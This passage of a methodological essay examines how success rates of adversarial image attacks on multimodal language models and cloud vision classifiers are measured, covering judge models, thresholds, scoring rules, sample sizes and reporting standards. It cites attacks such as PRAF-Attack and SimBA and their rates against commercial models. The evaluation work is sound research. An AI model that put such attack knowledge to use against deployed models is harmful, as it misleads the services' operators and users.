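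Some rankings are more stable. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) scores eight attacks at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 and reports that its own, PRAF-Attack, did best at every threshold. On GPT-4o, PRAF-Attack's success rate fell from 92.5 percent at 0.5 to 20.6 percent at 0.9. Two of the other attacks did change places on GPT-4o. MPCAttack led M-Attack-v2 by 87.9 to 83.9 percent at 0.5 but trailed it by 38.3 to 39.5 percent at 0.8. In the keyword tests of *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment*, the paper's own attack came first in 15 of 18 combinations of model and strictness.

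### How much the judge matters

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared their automatic judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 300 samples. The two agreed on 93.7 percent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. The roughly 19 disagreements could have shifted the measured attack success rate on this sample by at most 6.3 percentage points.

The judge may be less reliable on failed attacks, though. The two statistics together imply that about four in five verdicts fell in the same category. If that category was success, and all 19 disagreements were failed attacks that the judge called successful, then the judge would have been wrong about roughly a quarter of the failed attacks in the sample. Reporting how many failures were judged successes, and how many successes were judged failures, would show how close this scenario is to the truth.

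Good agreement for one judge at one threshold is also weak evidence about another judge. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) had two models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, rate the same 36,000 pairs of descriptions. The ratings had a correlation of 0.937, but a correlation ignores any constant difference between two sets of numbers, and GPT-6.1 Terra rated the pairs 0.116 higher on average. At a threshold of 0.5, its higher ratings raised PRAF-Attack's average success rate on one set of ImageNet pictures from 72.6 to 82.4 percent.

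The gap was wider on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects:

| Attacked model | Qwen3.8-27B as judge | GPT-6.1 Terra as judge | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 64.4% | 76.1% | 11.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 62.9% | 81.0% | 18.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 58.6% | 74.1% | 15.5 |
| GLM-4.6V Flash | 52.7% | 67.3% | 14.6 |
| Kimi-VL A3B | 49.2% | 64.2% | 15.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision 15B | 34.1% | 48.8% | 14.7 |

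The choice of judge also affected how useful the study's new method appeared. Shahgir and colleagues train a program that gives PRAF-Attack a better starting point. For Gemma on ObjectNet, this raised the success rate by 7.4 points with Qwen as judge and 2.7 points with GPT. GPT, the more lenient judge, had already passed most of the pairs, so fewer failures were left to convert. On ImageNet, the average rating rose by almost the same amount under both judges, 0.029 and 0.028. The average rating is therefore a steadier way to compare two attacks, although it doesn't show how many images fooled the model.

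The paper's rates for three recent commercial models come from the Qwen judge at a threshold of 0.5. From its usual random start, PRAF-Attack succeeded on 31.9 percent of the ImageNet pairs against GPT-6.1 Sol, 45.5 percent against Gemini 4 Argon and 69.1 percent against Claude Opus 5.5. A more lenient judge would probably have given higher rates for all three.

Setting a separate threshold for each judge can make their results comparable. A researcher could ask people to label a few hundred pairs as successes or failures, and choose the threshold for each judge that best reproduces those labels. If the average difference held across the whole scale, a threshold of 0.5 for GPT-6.1 Terra would be about as strict as 0.38 for Qwen.

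### When the judge and the attacked model are related

A judge might favour descriptions written by a model from its own family, because both learned similar phrasing. Here the same model wrote both descriptions, so this bias would not favour either one. Familiar phrasing could still make the judge more likely to decide that the two descriptions agree.

The ObjectNet results offer a rough check on whether the Qwen judge counts attacks on Qwen3-VL, a related model, as successes more readily than attacks on other models. Switching from the Qwen judge to the GPT judge raised the success rate on Qwen3-VL by less than on any other model, as we would expect if the Qwen judge had already inflated that rate. The switch also changed which model looked easiest to fool, from Qwen3-VL to Gemma. The attack had about the same success rate on both models under the Qwen judge, so the smaller increase on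 Qwen3-VL isn't explained by less room to rise.

Across the paper's three test sets and two versions of the attack, Qwen3-VL shows the smallest increase in five of the six comparisons, and InternVL in the other. This is weak evidence, because only one attacked model belongs to the Qwen family, and its descriptions may differ from the other models' descriptions in ways unrelated to the judge. A proper test would use several attacked models from each family and judges from both.

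The same question arises when GPT-4o matches the keywords for attacks on GPT-4o or GPT-5. Requiring a quote of the matching text limits the problem, since a person can check whether the quote supports the match. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use a shorter instruction, asking GPT-4o to return only the keywords that the description mentions or implies. Including implied keywords makes the test looser, because a description of a birthday party could imply a cake without mentioning one.

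### The request and the judge's version

The attacked model's answer depends on the request. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy write "Describe this image", while Shahgir and colleagues ask for one sentence of at most 20 words. A long answer has room for the background and small objects, so it is more likely to contain all the keywords. A short one may omit a true detail for lack of space. Researchers comparing two attacks should therefore use the same request for both.

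The two requests may have contributed to the conflicting success rates reported for M-Attack. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 9 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a threshold of 0.3. The PRAF-Attack study, which also limits answers to 20 words, reports 44.2 percent on a model it calls Claude-4.6, at the stricter threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce the success rate, so something else must differ. It could be the request, the judge, the images, the way each group ran the attack, or the exact version of Claude.

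Changing the judge's version can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues found the same success rate for M-Attack on GPT-4o at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7, so their judge gave virtually no ratings in between. The PRAF-Attack study gave its judge the same instructions, but the rate for the same attack and model fell from 47.8 percent at 0.6 to 38.3 percent at 0.7. The descriptions may have differed too, but a researcher who replaces the judge should rate the old descriptions again before comparing the results.

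### Two answers to the same clean image

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can describe the same image in different ways. For a photograph of a market, one answer might be "a man selling fruit" and the next "a busy street with colourful awnings". Both could be accurate, but a judge might rate their similarity at only 0.4.

The clean failure rate matters most for untargeted attacks, which succeed when the description of the attacked image no longer resembles the description of the clean image. For free text, this rate is how often two descriptions of the same clean image fail the same test. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack* reports an average untargeted success rate of 43.6 percent for an attack called X-Transfer on four open models. We need the clean failure rate to interpret that figure. If it were 25 percent, the attack would have added only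 18.6 points.

A researcher can measure the false success rate by asking the model for two descriptions of every clean image and scoring the second as if it came from an attacked image. This rate includes the effects of both the model's random variation and any mistakes by the judge.

A targeted attack is less likely to succeed by chance, because random variation will rarely change a description of a dog into one of a child eating cake. But the variation limits how high the success rate can go, because even if the attacked image affected the model exactly as the target image does, the two descriptions would not always match. If two descriptions of the same target image reached a rating of 0.9 only 30 percent of the time, PRAF-Attack's 20.6 percent on GPT-4o at that threshold would be about two thirds of the best possible result. Having the model describe each target image twice would show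 what the limit is.

Because answers vary randomly, researchers should also report how many they collected for each image. If an attacked image has a 30 percent chance of producing a successful description each time, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. A paper that counts the best of three answers will therefore report far more successes than one that uses only the first.

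One answer per image is enough to estimate the average chance of success, but not to show how that chance varies between images. A rate of 50 percent could mean that half the images fool the model every time, or that every image fools it half the time. In the second case, a user who doubts an answer could often discover the problem by asking again. Five answers per image would usually distinguish the two cases.

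## Comparing published success rates and testing the measures

We can score one set of responses by several rules to see how much the choice of rule matters. In this invented example, a service returns three labels for each of ten photographs, and two attacks alter all ten. The second column lists the labels that an equivalence dictionary accepts.

| Dataset label | Accepted labels | Clean response | After attack A | After attack B |
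|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basenji | Dog | Dog, Mammal, Grass | Mammal, Dog, Grass | Toy, Textile, Pattern |
| Tabby cat | Cat | Cat, Whiskers, Carnivore | Cat, Carnivore, Whiskers | unchanged |
| Baseball | Baseball | Sports, Sphere, Baseball | Baseball, Sphere, Sports | Food, Hamburger, Bread |
| Mug | Cup, Mug | Cup, Tableware, Ceramic | Tableware, Ceramic, Drinkware | unchanged |
| Computer keyboard | Computer Keyboard | Computer Keyboard, Computer, Desk | Input Device, Computer Keyboard, Computer | Building, Window, Facade |
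| School bus | Bus | Bus, Vehicle, Road | Vehicle, Bus, Road | unchanged |
| Parachute | Parachute | Parachute, Sky, Air Sports | Sky, Cloud, Umbrella | Jellyfish, Organism, Water |
| Goldfinch | Bird | Bird, Beak, Branch | Finch, Songbird, Wildlife | unchanged |
| Espresso | Coffee, Espresso | Tableware, Dishware, Saucer | Saucer, Dishware, Tableware | Coffee, Saucer, Tableware |
| Hippopotamus | Hippopotamus | Mammal, Snout, Water | Snout, Water, Mammal | unchanged |

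The first three rules in the next table work as described earlier, without a score threshold for the dictionary. The human judge counts an attack as successful if no returned label names the object identified by the dataset label or a category that object belongs to.

| Rule | A, all images | B, all images | A, without clean failures | B, without clean failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top label changed | 90% | 50% | 89% | 44% |
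| Original top three gone | 10% | 40% | 11% | 44% |
| Dictionary | 50% | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| Human judge | 20% | 40% | 11% | 44% |

The espresso image fails before any attack under both the dictionary and the judge, because none of its clean labels refers to coffee. The hippopotamus image fails only under the dictionary, which doesn't list "Mammal" as a correct label. The top-label and top-three rules have no clean failures of their own, so their last two columns leave out the espresso image, the only one whose clean response the judge rejected.

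Attack A's success rate ranges from 10 to 90 percent depending on the rule used to count successes. A mainly reorders true labels or swaps them for other true labels, and these changes count as successes under some rules but not others. Attack B's rate stays between 40 and 50 percent because B usually either replaces the whole response with false labels or changes nothing, and the result is then mostly the same under every rule.

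The ranking also reverses, with A ahead by 40 points under the top-label rule and B ahead under the top-three rule and the judge. They tie under the dictionary, but only because B happened to add "Coffee" to the espresso's labels, which corrected a clean failure. B leads when the clean failures are excluded.

For the goldfinch, attack A replaced "Bird" with "Finch" and "Songbird". Under three of the four rules, this is a success, although the new labels are more precise than the old one. Brunner and colleagues similarly argued in 2018 that untargeted attacks are not truly adversarial when a classifier has many redundant labels.

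A large gap also appears in real data. In the ImageNet study by Ozbulak and colleagues, every image they counted had a new, wrong top label. For 59.6 percent of these images, the attacked network had already ranked that label among its top three for the clean image. Those images kept at least one of their original top three labels, so at most 40.4 percent of the successes under the top-label rule would also count under the top-three rule.

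### What else differs between published rates

The table below compares three tests on Google Cloud Vision: SimBA (Guo, Gardner and colleagues), PPBA (Li and colleagues) and BASES (Cai and colleagues). The last column gives a 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard measure of a proportion's uncertainty that works fairly well for small samples.

| Attack | Year | Images | Rule | Queries per image | Success rate | 95% interval |
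|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 2019 | 50 random | Top three gone | up to 5,000 | 70% | 56–81% |
| PPBA | 2020 | 50 random | Top three gone | 314 on average for successes | 84% | 71–92% |
| BASES | 2022 | 100 that Google classified correctly | Top label changed | 2.9 on average | 91% | 84–95% |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each measures what it is supposed to measure. They write about attempts to make chatbots break their rules, but the argument applies here too. Comparing the two-year survival rate under a new treatment with the three-year rate under an old one would not show which treatment is better, however many patients took part. Ranking BASES above PPBA because its success rate is higher (91 against 84) would be the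 same mistake, since the two tests define success differently.

SimBA and PPBA do share a rule, but 50 images each are too few to show which succeeds more often. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in their success rates runs from about 3 percentage points in SimBA's favour to 30 in PPBA's. Smaller tests are even less precise. A success rate of 70 percent has an interval of about 48 to 85 percent with 20 images, compared with 67 to 73 percent with 1,000.

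Using a larger sample doesn't correct a flawed success rule. If attack A kept reordering true labels, its 90 percent success rate under the top-label rule would be just as misleading with a million photographs. Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish sampling variation from systematic mismeasurement, and they focus mainly on the latter.

The choice of images also affects the success rate. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) started with 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. They drew 10,000 random sets of 1,000 photographs from these. Success rates differed by as much as 12.5 percentage points between the highest and lowest sets.

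A spread this wide is roughly what would be expected by chance. When the success rate is near 50 percent, a random set of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The most extreme of 10,000 such sets should lie nearly four standard errors from the average on either side, but a single random set will usually be within three points of it.

Non-random selection is a greater concern. The same study found 9,615 photographs whose label changed for at least one of the seven networks after plain noise or a change of contrast. Attacks transferred far more often from these than from the other 9,410. Photographs also tended to be easier to attack when the network's second-highest score was close to its highest. A researcher who keeps only photographs that a service labels confidently will therefore probably report a lower success rate than one who doesn't filter them.

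Larger changes to the image make attacks easier, and the three tests limited these changes differently. PPBA and BASES capped the change to each pixel, while Guo, Gardner and colleagues measured the total size of the change. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) report that most of the attacks they discuss succeed nearly every time against ordinary networks when the limit is generous, but that halving it from 16 levels to 8 could drop success rates below 60 percent.

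Success also depends on how much the classifier reveals and how long the attack runs. Suya and colleagues report that, with 10,000 queries per image, the best targeted attack that saw only the top label succeeded 20 percent of the time, while attacks that saw every score almost always succeeded. For transfer attacks, they found that the usual practice of giving each attack the same number of steps on the surrogate can produce the wrong ranking. SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM after equal numbers of steps, but MIDI-FGSM ran almost twice as fast and did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images.

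Success rates also depend on how many labels the classifier returns, and Ilyas and colleagues found that this number varied from image to image for Google's classifier. Longer lists give both the correct label and the target label more places to appear, so they tend to lower untargeted success rates measured with a dictionary or a judge, and to raise targeted rates.

The dates differ too, and Google's classifier may have changed between the SimBA test in 2019 and the BASES test in 2022.

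Comparisons within one study avoid many of these problems. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* tests its own attack and an older one, TTP, on Google and accepts the same labels for both. The new attack averages 38 percent over five target labels, and TTP averages 12 percent. Accepting "Dog" for a bulldog probably helped both attacks, but the new one also leads by 23 percent to 4 percent on "parachute", for which only the exact label counts, so the ranking is much more reliable than either average.

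### What a survey of 164 attacks assumes about success

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks and used the corrupted-instance definition of success. They treated the alternative definitions from Diochnos and colleagues as equivalent to it, because the surveyed attacks start from correctly labelled images and assume that altering an image doesn't change what it shows.

That is correct when the classifier and the dataset share a list of labels, but the survey itself notes that this is often unrealistic. It describes the case closest to real services as one where the attacker's data has no overlap with the classifier's data or labels, and it notes that Google uses tens of thousands of labels. The definitions are not interchangeable on such a service.

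Suya and colleagues still offer useful practical advice. They recommend running transfer attacks until the success rate stops rising, comparing attacks by how long they take, and including hard cases such as targeted attacks and small changes to the input. Nearly every attack approaches 100 percent success in easy tests, which makes the attacks hard to tell apart. Following this advice would not correct a faulty scoring rule, but it could help a researcher rule out several other explanations for a difference between two success rates.

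### Attacks that skip the upload

Apart from any problem with labels, some laboratory success rates are too high because researchers alter the image at a stage an outside attacker can't reach. A customer of a cloud service uploads an image file, often a compressed JPEG, and the service decodes it and shrinks it to the size its network expects. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, point out that many researchers instead add the attacker's change after the resizing, directly to the numbers that enter the network.

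The shortcut helps an attack in several ways. Without it, JPEG compression may erase part of a small change, and the attack has many more pixels to search through in the full-size photograph. Resizing also ignores some pixels, so an attack that estimates the effect of changing them gets no information. The shortcut also let one popular attack, Bandits, send brightness values below 0 or above 255, which no image file can contain.

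Wu and colleagues tested three attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, with at most 1,000 queries per image. Square and Bandits succeeded much less often when they had to alter the image before encoding and resizing. SimBA's success rate was about 5 percent either way, so it could not have fallen by much.

To make such tests easier, they built DeepAPI, an open-source cloud service that runs three well-known ImageNet networks. It returns ImageNet's own labels, so scoring an attack on it requires no dictionary or judge. The lower success rates therefore point to a cause of inflation separate from the scoring rule, and a test needs both a sound rule and changes added before the upload to avoid both problems.

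This mistake affects laboratory rates that people quote as evidence about commercial services. It doesn't affect the tests on Google in the table above, because those images had to pass through Google's own processing.

The 5 percent for SimBA is hard to reconcile with the 70 percent that Guo, Gardner and colleagues reported on Google. The scoring rule can't explain the gap, because Wu and colleagues counted any change in the predicted label, which is easier to achieve than removing the top three labels. But they also allowed a fifth as many queries, limited the change to each pixel to about 13 brightness levels, and attacked different classifiers. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but the published results don't show which did.

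### Testing a rule where the truth is known

A researcher could test the scoring rules by hiding the labels of a classifier whose labels are known, scoring attacks by each rule, and comparing the scores with the true success rates. No published study appears to have done this in full, though several have done parts of it.

*Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* comes closest. It scores the same attacked images by 100 specific labels and by 20 broader ones, such as "tree" for an oak. One attack left an ordinary network with an accuracy of 0.01 percent on the specific labels and 24.89 percent on the broader ones. The attack's success rate was therefore almost 100 percent or about 75 percent, depending on the labels used.

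Two defended networks also changed order. Both were trained on attacked images, but the attacks used to train ADV-T always targeted a different broad category.

| Network | Accuracy under attack, specific | Accuracy under attack, broad | Conditional success, specific | Conditional success, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV | 21.4% | 37.8% | 64% | 46% |
| ADV-T | 17.2% | 41.3% | 73% | 45% |

ADV resists the attack better when success is measured with the specific labels, but ADV-T does better with the broad ones. The last two columns estimate the conditional success rate from the clean accuracies in the paper, assuming that images the network got wrong before the attack stayed wrong. With the broad labels, the two networks' estimated rates are only one point apart, so most of ADV-T's apparent advantage came from its higher accuracy on clean images.

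The study then ran a different attack, which tried every label outside the correct broad category. ADV was now more accurate than ADV-T on the broad labels too, at 24.6 percent against 22.1 percent. Rescoring old images by a broader rule therefore doesn't show how well an attack aimed at that rule could have done.

A full test would need two researchers. The first takes an ImageNet network, perhaps through DeepAPI, which can return up to ten labels, and writes a program to translate its output. The program renames some labels, merges all the dog breeds into "Dog", adds broader labels such as "Mammal", and drops labels with low scores. The second researcher, who sees only the translated responses, attacks the network, builds an equivalence dictionary, recruits a judge, and scores every response by each rule. The first researcher reveals the translation only after this scoring is finished.

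The people testing the measures have to agree beforehand on what counts as a real success. If an attack changes the network's answer from "basenji" to "beagle", the translated response contains "Dog" both times. The network has made a new mistake, but the customer hasn't received a false label. For scoring commercial services, it makes sense to count a real success only when the response loses the most specific correct label that the translation allows, which is "Dog" here.

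The comparison has to be made for each image. Suppose an attack really succeeds on 40 of 100 images, and a rule counts 30 of those 40 along with 10 of the other 60. The reported rate is 40 percent, which is exactly right, even though the rule misjudged 20 images. With another attack the errors might not cancel. Let *s* be the share of real successes that the rule counts and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts. If the true success rate is *t*, the measured rate *m* is

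m = ts + (1 − t)f, so t = (m − f) / (s − f).

In this example, *s* is 0.75 and *f* is one sixth. If the same rule measured 60 percent for another attack, the corrected rate would be about 74 percent.

That correction works only if the rule makes errors equally often for both attacks. In the ten-image example, if we take the judge's verdicts as correct and leave out the espresso, the top-label rule wrongly counts seven of attack A's eight failures as successes, and none of attack B's five. No single correction could fix both success rates, so a test should estimate the rule's errors separately for each kind of attack.

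The test should also use several translations from specific labels to broad ones. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) found that the choice of grouping can change the robustness results considerably. Splitting ten classes into animals and objects gave a network better protection at the broad level than splitting them arbitrarily into the first five and the last five. The results also depend on the network. In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021), attacks on defended networks almost never moved images from one broad group of classes to another.

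Automatic judges need the same treatment. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) uses WordNet to build broader labels for its evaluation, because getting a classifier to call a great white shark a tiger shark is too easy. But *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP was better than WordNet at identifying the labels least similar to a given one, and about equally good at identifying the most similar. A mismatch rule based on WordNet could therefore give different results from one based on CLIP.

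Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, offer a useful example of how to check targeted attacks. Attackers of CLIP and similar models often report the attacked model's own similarity score between the altered image and the target text. Yang and Zhou compared this score with the output of an independent ImageNet classifier. They first checked the classifier by blending real photographs of the target into clean images at strengths of 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, and its evidence for the target rose with each step. To remove changes unrelated to the target, they subtracted the average change for 16 randomly chosen other labels.

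Ranking the three models in the main comparison by similarity score gave the exact reverse of ranking them by independent evidence. An exact reversal would happen by chance one time in six, and the full set of six models showed no consistent relationship between the two rankings. These results are still a good reason not to compare models by their own scores.

Their results also show that a calibration can be imprecise. They used the evidence produced by a 50 percent blend as a reference level. This level was 5.37 on their scale, and none of the 27 attack results reached it. When they repeated the measurement on other images, the level was 4.65, which three of the 27 results would have reached.

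Researchers could also send such blends to a commercial service. If the service returns "Parachute" for a 25 percent blend but never for an attacked image, the attack has not produced even modest evidence for the target.

A rule that passed the hidden-label test might still fail on Google's classifier, because an ImageNet network has to divide its confidence among exclusive labels and a commercial service doesn't. The test is better at exposing bad rules, since a rule that misjudges attacks on a known network is unlikely to do better on an unknown one.

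### What to report, and what it costs

A short reporting standard would let readers check for most of these problems. The estimates below are for a transfer attack on 100 images, at the $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Google charged in the earlier studies. They allow half a minute to judge each response, about as long as Zhao and colleagues took, including their screenshots.

| Item | What to publish | Extra cost |
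|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | Labels compared, score cut-off, maximum number of labels, and when the attack stops | A paragraph |
| Clean failure rate | Share of unaltered images that the rule already counts as successes | 15 cents and 50 minutes of judging |
| Noise control | Success rate of random noise within the same limit | 15 cents and 50 minutes of judging |
| Conditional rate | Successes among images that passed when clean, with the number of images and a 95% interval | A few minutes of arithmetic |
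| Two or more measures | For example, the top-label rule and a human judge | Minutes for a label comparison, or 50 minutes for judging the attacked images |
| Dated raw responses | Every label and score, with the date of the query | Storage |
| Annotator agreement | How often two judges agree, and the success rate according to each | 2.5 hours for a second judge to read all 300 responses |

The whole list adds about 30 cents in queries and five hours of work. An equivalence dictionary would take longer, especially if the images come from many classes.

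The noise control is needed because a high success rate alone is weak evidence that an attack is clever, though it is the item researchers are most likely to consider unnecessary. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) reported success rates of about 100 percent on five cloud platforms with attacks based on image processing, although those services have changed since then.

Query attacks cost more to check. With a limit of 500 queries per image, giving random noise the same number of attempts on 100 images could take 50,000 queries, or $75. Rerunning the attack with a different stopping rule could cost another $75. A researcher who can't afford this could run both checks on 20 of the images for at most $30, though the rates would be rough.

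Besides the exact rule, the most important item for a paper to include is the raw responses to the clean and attacked images. Readers could then calculate the clean failure rate and the conditional rate, try other rules, and have their own judges assess the responses. They couldn't reliably add the noise control later, because the service might have changed.
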